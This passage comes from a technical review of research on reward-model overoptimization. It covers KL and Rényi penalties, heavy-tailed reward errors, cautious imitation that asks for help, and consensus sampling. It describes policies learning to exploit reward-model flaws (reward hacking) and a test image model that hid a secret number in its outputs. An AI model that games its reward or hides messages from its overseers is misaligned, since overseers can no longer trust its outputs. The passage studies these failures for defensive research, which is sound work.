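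Real networks can also be less uncertain about unprecedented situations than the theorem requires. A network trained on many examples of people refusing to do harm might generalize that refusal to a new situation more confidently than a careful Bayesian would. It would then give harmful behaviour a probability below 2^(−Δ), making it a safer base policy. Cohen and colleagues similarly advise developers not to aim for ideal Bayesian imitation when the imitator is meant to restrain an optimizer.

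*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025), by two of the same researchers, defends imitation without optimization. It answers six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an imitator that did would be imitating humans very poorly. This is compatible with Theorem 1, which concerns an optimizer that selects strategies the imitator would almost never follow on its own.

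### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the Bayesian average with a minimum, a method from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). The imitator ranks its hypotheses by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept hypotheses gives it. When these hypotheses disagree, the minimums add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability, the imitator asks the human demonstrator what to do.

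Suppose two hypotheses remain and there are two possible actions. In a familiar situation, both hypotheses assign the actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so the imitator does the same and never asks for help. In a new situation, one hypothesis still assigns 0.9 and 0.1, but the other assigns 0.2 and 0.8. The imitator takes each action with the lower of its two probabilities, 0.2 for the first and 0.1 for the second, and asks for help the remaining 70 percent of the time.

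The cautious imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any of its kept hypotheses assigns, so one hypothesis can rule out a behaviour that a Bayesian average would still allow. If the hypothesis that correctly describes the people is among those kept, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the people do. Any policy is then at least as far in KL from the imitator as from the people, so a KL budget is at least as strict when measured from the imitator. The chance that the correct hypothesis ever drops out is at most α divided by its starting weight.

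This guarantee requires the correct hypothesis to be in the collection from the start, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda admit is often unrealistic. It also requires a suitable α, and they have no general method for choosing one. A smaller α keeps more hypotheses, so the imitator is safer but asks more often.

They prove that the probability of asking for help at each step, cubed and summed over all time, has a finite expected total, so requests for help become rarer. They also simulated a travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients, with about half a million hypotheses and α = 10⁻¹⁴. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. The safety guarantee is strong in this example, since the chance of losing the correct hypothesis is at most about 5 in a billion if all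 hypotheses start with equal weight. The theorem's limit on the sum of cubes, around 2 × 10⁵⁰, is far too loose to be informative, because asking at every step would make the sum only 32,768.

Later work on asking for help uses different assumptions. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) proves that, in general, an algorithm is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe unless it keeps asking at a steady rate. The rate can fall to zero if the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable in the standard sense. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to agents that also seek reward in environments where some mistakes are permanent. The agent's total requests for help and total shortfall in reward both grow more slowly than the time it runs. These results make asking for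 help a more credible strategy, but they don't supply a cautious base policy for a language model.

Nobody can compute the minimum over all plausible programs, and Cohen and colleagues say finding a practical approximation is an open problem. They suggest an ensemble of models might be a start, but are reluctant to endorse one where catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant hypotheses.

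Consensus sampling, the method of Kalai and colleagues described earlier, is related to this idea, and developers can already use it. It draws an output from a randomly chosen model and compares the probabilities that all the models assign to it. The closer the lowest probabilities are to the rest, the more likely the method is to accept the output. It abstains after a set number of rejected draws. In a test with 30 image prompts, two of the three sources were the same image model, Janus-Pro-7B, and the third secretly encoded a 20-digit number in its pictures. Consensus sampling never returned a picture with a hidden number, and it never abstained when allowed up to four draws.

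However, two copies of one model agree perfectly, while separately trained language models may overlap very little on long outputs. Consensus also removes only behaviours that the safe models don't share. Several imitators trained on similar text would probably all assign some probability to the same simple behaviours, and the theorem guarantees this for Solomonoff imitators.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong, discussing Cohen and colleagues' paper, suggested requiring outputs to look normal at several scales, such as token by token and in a high-level summary. A summary is a function of the output, so by the data-processing inequality, the summaries' divergence from the base policy's summaries can't exceed D. A second check against the same base policy would therefore add nothing to a budget for the whole output. It could help only if developers trained a separate model of normal summaries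 that gave strange ones less probability than the base policy does.

Other commenters objected that a policy restricted to what people might do can't exceed human abilities. Curing malaria, for example, may require steps no person would think of, even though people would readily recognize the cure as good. Cohen and colleagues accept much of this, and say that their method offers decent superhuman performance without catastrophe, not the best performance possible. This limit seems acceptable for an agent that could do irreversible harm, but the cautious imitator might ask for help most often on problems people can't solve.

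## Measured tails of reward models

These proofs don't show whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues examined Starling 7B-alpha and an OpenAssistant model built on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia. Both are open models that had done reasonably well on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, but they date from 2023, so the results describe an earlier generation. They concluded that the scores were consistent with light tails. This is probably right for the bulk of the text they sampled, but their samples were too small to rule out rare outputs with enormous scores.

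One sample was 30,000 sequences of 1,024 uniformly random tokens. The other was 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens, which the language model Llama 7B-chat generated from five random starting tokens. Starling scored both samples, and the Pythia model scored only the random sequences. (The paper's text names Llama instead of Starling as the second scorer of the random sequences, but the plots show Starling's scores.) The Llama sample is more relevant because the theorems concern the tail under the base policy π₀.

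### How to read the plots

A normal probability plot pairs each score with the value expected at its rank in a normal sample of the same size. For example, the highest of 16,000 scores is paired with a value about 4 standard deviations above the mean. Normally distributed scores form a straight line, and a heavier right tail bends the line upward at its right end.

An exponential probability plot does the same with an exponential distribution, in which the k-th highest of n values is close to ln(n/k). This plot is the most useful of the three for judging a KL penalty, because its horizontal axis is essentially ln(1/p), where p is the fraction of base outputs that score at least as high. With a penalty coefficient of β, extreme outputs are worth producing once their reward advantage exceeds β ln(1/p), which is a straight line of slope β on this plot. If the tail is heavy, the curve keeps getting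 steeper and eventually crosses every such line.

The Hill estimator measures how slowly a power-law tail falls. If the chance of exceeding x is proportional to 1/xᵃ, then among scores above a high threshold, the logarithm of the ratio of score to threshold averages 1/a. The estimator takes the k highest scores, uses the next one down as the threshold, and averages these logarithms. Researchers repeat this for many values of k. Under a power law the estimates settle near 1/a, while under a light tail they drift toward zero as the threshold rises.

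| Scores | Normal plot | Exponential plot | Hill estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia model, random tokens | Close to normal | Not reported | Not reported |
| Starling, random tokens | Heavier than normal | Could be light or heavy, with one outlier | About 0.20 over part of the range, unstable elsewhere |
| Starling, text from Llama | Close to normal | Bends downward, so light | Never settles |

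The result for Starling on random tokens is ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues consider the Hill estimates consistent with a light tail, and they give more weight to the Llama sample because Llama is a more reasonable base policy than random typing. That's a fair reason to discount the outlier, but an estimate of 0.20 tells us very little by itself. The next table gives the estimates to expect from 30,000 draws:

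| Distribution | Top 300 scores | Top 30 scores | Top 300, after adding 5 to every score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal (light) | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Exponential with mean 1 (light) | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Lognormal (heavy) | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Power law, 1/x⁵ (heavy) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

With only 30 scores, the estimate for the power law has a standard error of about 0.04, so the power law is hard to distinguish from the exponential. The last column shows a more serious problem. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't affect training, and comparisons between replies can't determine the constant. But the constant changes the Hill estimate enough to make the power law's tail look lighter than the exponential's. It stops mattering at high enough thresholds, but a sample of this size has few scores there.

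### Searching for high scores

Random sampling seldom finds extreme scores, so Kwa and colleagues also ran a search that repeatedly altered a sequence's tokens to raise Starling's score. The best sequence it found scored 2.24 and had a log probability of about −1,340 under Llama 2-chat. That score is far below the level at which a KL penalty fails. With β = 0.1, a sequence that improbable would have to score 134 points above average to outweigh the penalty.

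The paper reports a gain of 0.026 from using this sequence 1 percent of the time, which is correct only if Llama's average reward is −0.33. The printed formula uses +0.33, which would make the gain 0.019. Either gain is tiny. By comparison, tilting a normally distributed reward with the same KL divergence, 13.35 nats, would raise its average by 5.2 standard deviations.

The search is weaker evidence about the tail than it appears from these numbers, because it optimized only the score. The sequence's log probability works out to about −10 per token, close to the −10.4 of a token picked at random from Llama's vocabulary of 32,000. The program would have ranked a sequence with the same score and a base probability of one in a billion no higher, even though at β = 0.1 that sequence would be worth producing and the one it found is not. Many other sequences may also score above 2.24, and their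 total probability under Llama could be far larger than this one's.

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they searched only a small part of the space and that stronger methods might find heavier tails. They suggest that the results in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* might arise because error and true utility are dependent, or because OpenAI's reward models have heavy-tailed errors even if open models don't.

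### What a sample can miss

A sample of 16,000 outputs has a 20 percent chance of missing a kind of output that occurs once in 10,000, and an 85 percent chance of missing one that occurs once in 100,000. Suppose a reward model's scores are normal except that one output in a million scores 1,000. All three plots would almost certainly look normal, because 98 percent of samples would not include such an output. Yet a policy with a KL budget of 10 nats could produce such an output 76 percent of the time.

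The plots can therefore support conclusions about rarer outputs only if the tail keeps the same shape beyond the sample. That assumption is reasonable for river floods, where the same physical process causes moderate and extreme events. It is less reasonable for a reward model, because a reply that exploits a flaw may get its score in a different way from a good reply. Real scores also have a maximum, and a small sample can't show how high it is.

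Even a perfect measurement of the proxy reward U would leave the error X uncertain. Kwa and colleagues say that light-tailed scores strongly indicate light-tailed error, because otherwise the tails of X and the true utility V would have to cancel, which they consider unusual. But such cancellation is easy to imagine for harmful replies. If one reply in a million does enormous harm and the reward model rates it as ordinary, V is hugely negative, X is hugely positive, and U looks normal. Training on U creates no particular incentive to produce that reply, so it is less dangerous than a harmful reply with a huge score, but measuring U would not reveal the problem.

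The opposite mistake is to assume that a heavy tail in U comes from error, when it could come from true utility. Telling the two apart requires judging the highest-scoring outputs independently, which is more useful than estimating the tail's shape more precisely.

### How fragile the estimates are

Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, tested how easily a study of this kind can go wrong. Zhou measured toxicity scores, so the results are evidence about the statistical methods, not about reward models. Four language models each continued 30,000 prompts, and the classifier Detoxify estimated the probability that each continuation was toxic. Zhou fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which the highest scores exceeded a threshold. This gives an estimate of the tail index, ξ, which is positive for power laws (1/a for a tail of 1/xᵃ), zero for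 exponential and normal tails, and negative for many distributions with a maximum. Unlike the Hill estimate, this estimate doesn't change when every score shifts by the same amount.

Zhou found three apparent effects that turned out to be false:

- In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise the index from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts the difference shrank from 0.28 to 0.009. A standard test of fit had raised no objection to the pilot.
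- On the full samples, the indices were between 0.91 and 1.21, which would mean extremely heavy tails. But probabilities can't exceed 1, and many scores were piling up just below that limit. After Zhou converted the probabilities to log odds, which have no limit, the indices fell to between −0.18 and 0.
- Two models seemed to have different tails when the threshold was the 97th percentile, but not at any of the four other thresholds.

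Detecting a difference of 0.1 between two indices requires at least 1,570 scores above the threshold in each sample, or about 31,000 outputs if the threshold is the 95th percentile. Comparing one sample with a known value requires half as many, so the 16,000 Llama outputs were just about enough to distinguish an index of 0.1 from zero, provided the tail already has its final shape at the 95th percentile.

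Zhou notes that Kwa and colleagues neither fitted such a distribution nor systematically checked whether their results were stable across thresholds, but finds their conclusion consistent with the corrected toxicity results. The problem with probabilities near 1 doesn't affect their measurements, because Starling's scores have no built-in upper limit.

However, an index of zero would not show that a KL budget limits the average reward. The lognormal distribution and tails like e^(−√x) also have an index of zero, but both are heavy-tailed and no KL budget provides a limit under either. The Hill estimator can miss these tails too, since its estimates for a lognormal also drift toward zero. The exponential plot can reveal them because it bends upward for both.

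### The scale of the scores

Converting probabilities to log odds made Zhou's tails look light without changing the order of any two outputs. Zhang and colleagues instead made light tails heavy. They write that common open reward models often look approximately light-tailed on the kind of prompts they were trained for, and the scores of their own reward model, built on the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, looked light-tailed too. They therefore had to create heavy tails to study them, for example by raising the absolute value of each score to the eighth power and keeping its sign. This turns a score of 2 into 256 and a score of 4 into 65,536, so normally distributed scores become heavy-tailed while their ranking stays the same.

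The heaviness of a reward model's tail therefore depends partly on the scale of its scores. The scale does not affect best-of-n or a quantilizer, which use only the ranking, but it matters a great deal in training with a KL penalty, which weighs reward against KL divergence in nats. A developer who rescales rewards before training should measure the tail after rescaling.

### Differences between prompts

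Pooling the outputs for many prompts can also hide a heavy tail. If only one prompt in 10,000 leads to extreme scores, a sample of 16,000 outputs, one per prompt, would contain one or two such cases. Pooling can also make a tail look heavy when it isn't heavy for any single prompt. If scores are normally distributed for every prompt but much more spread out for some than for others, the combined scores have heavier tails than a normal distribution.

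Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, scored 1,024 replies to each of 500 prompts with a 3-billion-parameter reward model and found that the shape of the upper tail varied widely from prompt to prompt. They call a prompt heavy-tailed if many of its replies score close to the maximum, and light-tailed if such replies are very rare. This is nearly the opposite of the concern about KL budgets, which is about rare scores far above the rest. Their results are therefore not evidence that reward models produce huge outliers, but they are a good reason not to assume that all prompts have the same tail.

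Measuring each prompt also leaves little data for each estimate. Hsu and colleagues use a version of the Hill estimator based on the highest √N of N scores, or 32 of 1,024, so sampling error alone is about 18 percent of the estimate. They warn that the estimates become very noisy with fewer than 50 replies. A thousand replies would give almost no information about an output that the base policy produces once in a million draws.

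### Heavy tails during optimization

Training can find outputs that a sample from the base policy would not contain. Zhang and colleagues used 5,000 prompts from real conversations to train a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to exploit Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a 2025 reward model. They compared a KL penalty with Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4, all with β = 1. For each run, they calculated the average of e^(tU) over the policy's outputs, which estimates the exponential moment that must be finite for a KL budget to limit the average reward.

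With the KL penalty, this average grew faster with t than it would for a standard normal distribution. The excess was smaller with the Rényi penalties, and smallest at order 4. Zhang and colleagues describe the KL result as a heavy tail that arises from exploiting the reward model, with no artificial change to the scores. They compare the KL run with a normal curve and with the Rényi runs, but don't report how the policy's scores were distributed before training, so we can't tell from this result how much heavier training made the tail.

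Faster growth also doesn't prove that the tail is heavy in the strict sense. Suppose 99 percent of a policy's scores are standard normal and the other 1 percent follow the same distribution shifted up by 10 points. At t = 1 the average of e^(tU) is 365, compared with 1.65 for the standard normal, yet this distribution is light-tailed. A policy that occasionally uses a learned exploit would produce similar scores. The average is finite in any finite sample, so it can't be used to determine whether the true exponential moment is infinite.

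The result is still a warning against relying on measurements from before training. If rewards are normal under π₀, exponential tilting shifts their average but leaves them normal with the same spread. A trained policy with a much longer right tail probably produces high-scoring outputs that were too rare to appear in an ordinary sample from π₀, or has moved toward the reward model's errors in a way that tilting would not. Developers can check for this by plotting the scores throughout training and reading the highest-scoring outputs. If they use the trained policy as the base policy for another round, its tail determines what a KL budget can guarantee in that round.

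## Training experiments with misspecified rewards

Researchers can't observe true utility in ordinary training, so they can't tell when a rising proxy reward stops improving it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, avoided this problem by using a reward model in place of human labellers. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, supplied the true reward V and labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. The researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model against each proxy, using best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score as the policy moved away from π₀.

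The gold score rose and then fell. With d = √D and positive constants a and b, these formulas fit the gain in gold score well:

best-of-n: d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b ln d).

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from results up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats of KL divergence, and then tested it up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b, where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. The reinforcement-learning curve returns to its starting value at e² (about 7.4) times the divergence at its peak.

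Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the policy could move further before the gold score fell. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The gold score rose less for a 6-billion-parameter policy than for the smaller one, but it peaked at almost the same divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it, so the same D can correspond to very different amounts of optimization under different methods.

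### What the KL penalty changed

Gao and colleagues used no KL penalty in most of their reinforcement learning experiments. When they varied the penalty, it raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, as expected from the tilting formula. The gold score at that divergence didn't measurably improve, so the extra proxy reward was essentially all error. The penalty made the gold score level off earlier, much like stopping an unpenalized run early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

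The penalty can still help, since a run that settles before the peak avoids the decline. But developers need to know where the peak is to choose the right β, and they can't find it from the proxy reward. The training algorithm, PPO, also discourages large steps away from a recent version of the policy. This indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty for diverging from π₀, and the researchers didn't know why.

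They also used their formula to estimate the value of collecting fresh labels and retraining the proxy during training. If k rounds each cover a distance d/k and the constants stay the same, the total gain is d(a − b ln d + b ln k). Retraining therefore adds b d ln k to the gold score. This is a prediction, not an experimental result, and it must fail for large k because the predicted gain grows without limit.

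### Why true reward fell

These results are hard to reconcile with the measurements in the previous section. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues sampled looked light-tailed, and if errors are independent of true utility and have sufficiently light tails, more optimization should keep raising V. Gao and colleagues had noticed a similar conflict. They proved that if V and the error are independent and both normal, the average gold score must rise steadily with the proxy score. In their experiments it didn't, so at least one of those assumptions was false.

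They mainly blame replies unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Kwa and colleagues instead blame dependence between the proxy's error and the true utility V. These explanations are compatible, because a proxy that overrates bad replies unlike those in its training data has errors that depend on V.

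Alternatively, OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors. How far true reward falls can help decide between these explanations. Heavy tails can cancel the gain from best-of-n, but as we saw earlier, selecting replies by score can't push true reward below its starting value if X and V are independent. The fitted best-of-n curve does fall below that value at large enough divergences.

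Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, report a fall of this kind in language-model training, again with a larger reward model as the true reward. Without a penalty, the median true reward dropped from 16.37 under the base policy to 9.16. This is strong evidence of dependence, but not proof, because reinforcement learning doesn't have to reweight replies by their scores alone.

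Best-of-n offers a more direct test. Best-of-60,000 makes no reply more than 60,000 times as likely, so errors that spoil its results must be common enough to appear in samples of roughly that size. With a gold model, researchers can put the gold and proxy scores on the same scale and calculate the error X for every sampled reply. Plotting X against the utility V would show the error's tail and how the error depends on utility, which a plot of proxy scores can't show.

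The decline also occurs without a separate reward model, as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found for DPO and similar methods. It used GPT-4's judgments of which reply was better in place of a gold score, and the reinforcement-learning formula fit the resulting win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in D. Correcting for reply length didn't remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

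### How the amount of data limits the gain

The proxy's training data may explain where the gains stop. Aouad and colleagues model the true rewards of different replies as independent normal variables with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, and a policy has no information about the others. If a fraction s of replies is relevant to any given prompt, the gain in V is at most

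σ √( 2 × min( D, ln(1 + 2sM) ) ).

Divergence beyond ln(1 + 2sM) can't raise this limit. With s = 0.01, for example, 600 comparisons support a budget of about 2.6 nats, and 500 times as many (300,000) support only about 8.7.

To test the dependence on M, they used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n reached for n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in these peaks and a line in ln M explained 99.0 percent, which is too close to distinguish the two. With noise-free labels, the square root fitted the larger proxies better. In all the tests, they selected or reweighted replies from a fixed pool, and they leave policy training and human labels to future work.

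The theory explains a plateau in true reward better than a decline. In the construction that nearly reaches the limit, the proxy is the best possible estimate of V given the data. Its average error is therefore zero under any policy that uses only those data, so optimizing it further wastes effort but does not lower true reward. True reward falls only if the proxy overrates the replies that the policy produces more often after training.

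### Heavy-tailed rewards and Rényi penalties

Zhang and colleagues tested whether stronger divergences prevent the decline. They used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that generates several replies to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. One experiment used the artificially heavy tails from the previous section, made by raising scores to a power. In the other, the policy learned to exploit a reward model directly. Both experiments set β to 1 and used a separate reward model to evaluate the results.

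| | Artificially heavy tails | Direct exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters |
| Reward optimized | Scores from a 0.5-billion-parameter model, raised to the power 1, 6, 8 or 10 | Scores from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model |
| Judge | Skywork model with 1.7 billion parameters | Smaller OpenAssistant model |
| Orders of divergence | 1 (KL) to 10 | 1 (KL), 2 and 4 |
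| Judge's score under KL | Rose, then collapsed for powers above 1 | Rose, then declined |
| Judge's score at higher orders | Usually rose, then levelled off | Rose, then levelled off |

The theory of Rényi penalties gives reason to hope for this pattern, but the comparison favours the higher orders. Rényi divergence never falls as its order rises, so with the same β, the penalty at a higher order is at least as strong and can be much stronger. With β = 1, the penalty on the earlier example's worst policy within 0.1 nats of KL would be 0.1 points under KL and 5 points under order 2.

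The plateau may therefore mean only that the higher-order runs stayed closer to the base policy. A stronger KL penalty might have produced the same curve, since the penalty worked like early stopping in OpenAI's experiments. A fair test would tune β separately for each order and compare the judge's scores at equal KL divergence. Zhang and colleagues report no such comparison. Their plot of the judge's score against the proxy reward is a fairer basis for comparison, and it shows the score increasing at higher orders "over the observed range". It is unclear whether those runs reached the proxy rewards at which the judge's score began to decline in the KL runs.

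The divergence estimates are also weak. In the first experiment they come from only 16 prompts. At order 10, the estimate depends on an average of the ninth power of the probability ratio, so a single reply can determine most of it.

### Whether the training signal was heavy-tailed

The first experiment has another problem. Standard GRPO also divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. With four replies to a prompt, as in this experiment, no reply's reward can be more than about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, whether it is 10 or 10,000. If the researchers used this version, the normalized rewards that guided training had no heavy tail. If they didn't, raising scores to a high power also changed the size of typical rewards relative to the penalty. In either case, we can't attribute the collapse simply to the tail of the reward.

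The reported figures for the transformed tail don't settle this. Raising the scores in the KL run to the eighth power increases the average of e^(tU) at t = −0.4 from 1.8 to about 5.8 million. At a negative t, the lowest scores dominate this average, so the increase is evidence of extremely low rewards, whereas KL budgets fail because of extremely high ones.

As a check, they also added random noise with a heavy-tailed Weibull distribution to the rewards. They describe the same contrast between KL and the higher orders in both versions, but they give detailed results for the noise only for orders 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Without a KL run, the stable curves don't show that a higher order made any difference. The noise also averages zero for every reply. If training draws it afresh each time it scores a reply, the policy gains nothing on average by seeking out noisy replies.

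The second experiment is closer to the real concern because the high rewards come from flaws in an actual reward model. However, its judge scored each answer without the prompt, so its scores couldn't reflect whether the answer was relevant. The comparison was again at equal β.

A judge that is itself a model has further limits. Laidlaw and colleagues found that a policy could exploit their larger reward model too, so they didn't train a language model on it as an upper benchmark. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models may resemble one another, and that their method leaves out differences between the labels and what people actually intend. A steady score from a second model is better evidence than a rising proxy reward, but it wouldn't reveal a flaw that both models share.

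### Penalizing the situations a policy reaches

For agents that act over many steps, what a penalty compares may matter more than which divergence it uses. A standard KL penalty compares the actions two policies would choose in the same state. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare the policies' occupancy measures, which describe how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later steps counting for less.

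In one example, a system gives insulin to people with diabetes, and its proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less insulin at each step hardly changes the distribution of actions, but over time it moves patients' glucose levels far outside the healthy range. By the chain rule, differences in action accumulate in the states that follow. If each step counts 1 percent less than the one before, the KL divergence between occupancy measures can be up to 100 times the average divergence between action choices.

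They also prove a lower bound on the change in true reward. Suppose V and U have correlation r > 0 under the base policy, and rescale both to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 there. Then U = rV + √(1 − r²) W, where W also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with V. The chi-squared inequality limits the average of W under π to √χ², so

E_π[V] ≥ ( E_π[U] − √( (1 − r²) χ² ) ) / r.

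The bound requires only finite variances, not independence or light tails. By the same inequality, the proxy gain cannot exceed √χ², and the bound is positive only if the gain is a large fraction of this maximum. With r = 0.5, it must be at least 87 percent. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 and normally distributed proxy rewards gains 2.67, while √χ² is 9.95. The bound then allows true reward to fall by about 12 standard deviations. The guarantee is useful mainly for small changes to the base policy.

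The experiments are more encouraging. The table gives median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. For each type of penalty, it uses the strength that gave the best result:

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on occupancy | Chi-squared on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.7 | −11.2 |
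| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes in a simple grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Language-model training | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | Same as actions | 16.94 |

Optimizing the proxy without a penalty did worse than the base policy on every task. For glucose control, nearly all the improvement came from penalizing occupancy instead of actions, and switching from KL to chi-squared added little. Switching to chi-squared made a large difference only in the grid task. In the pandemic task, a version that compared only states scored −10.2 with KL and −10.7 with chi-squared, so KL did slightly better.

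For language models that write a single reply, the two kinds of penalty are the same, because the reply is the only action. Chi-squared did 0.13 points better there, but the KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27, so five runs are weak evidence that it is better on average. Its results varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.07.

Choosing the best strength for each penalty makes this a fairer comparison than one at equal β. But the researchers chose the strengths using the true reward, which developers usually can't observe. They also had to train a second network to estimate the occupancy divergence, since it has no simple formula. This network may be unreliable for states that the base policy almost never reaches. Kwa and colleagues add that KL still has its weakness with heavy tails when it is applied to occupancy measures.

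### Clipping the penalty

Most RLHF methods still include a KL term, according to *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026), but the quantity these methods compute often differs from the divergence in the theorems. Rare replies can have extreme log ratios that destabilize training, so methods commonly clip each sampled reply's log ratio, ln(π/π₀), to between −τ and τ, for some threshold τ.

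Tang and colleagues analyse this as a trade-off. A lower threshold reduces sampling noise, but it changes the objective, which introduces an error that more data can't remove. Their bound on the noise is proportional to 1 + 2βτ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. With β = 0.1, reducing τ from 50 to 10 lowers this factor from 11 to 3.

For safety, the change in the objective matters more than the noise. Clipping caps the penalty for any reply at βτ, however rare the reply is under π₀. With β = 0.1 and τ = 10, a reply with base probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰ is worth producing every time once its reward advantage exceeds 1 point, compared with the 23 points calculated earlier for the full penalty.

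Clipping the log ratio at τ also removes the protection that a KL penalty gives against light-tailed errors, because the total penalty can never exceed βτ. If rewards are normally distributed and have no maximum, the policy's score can keep rising after the penalty reaches that cap, so the objective has no upper limit. Real reward models have a maximum, but the capped penalty can restrain the policy only if that maximum is not much more than βτ above ordinary scores. Developers who clip the log ratio to stabilize training therefore need some other limit on the rare replies whose ratios they clip.
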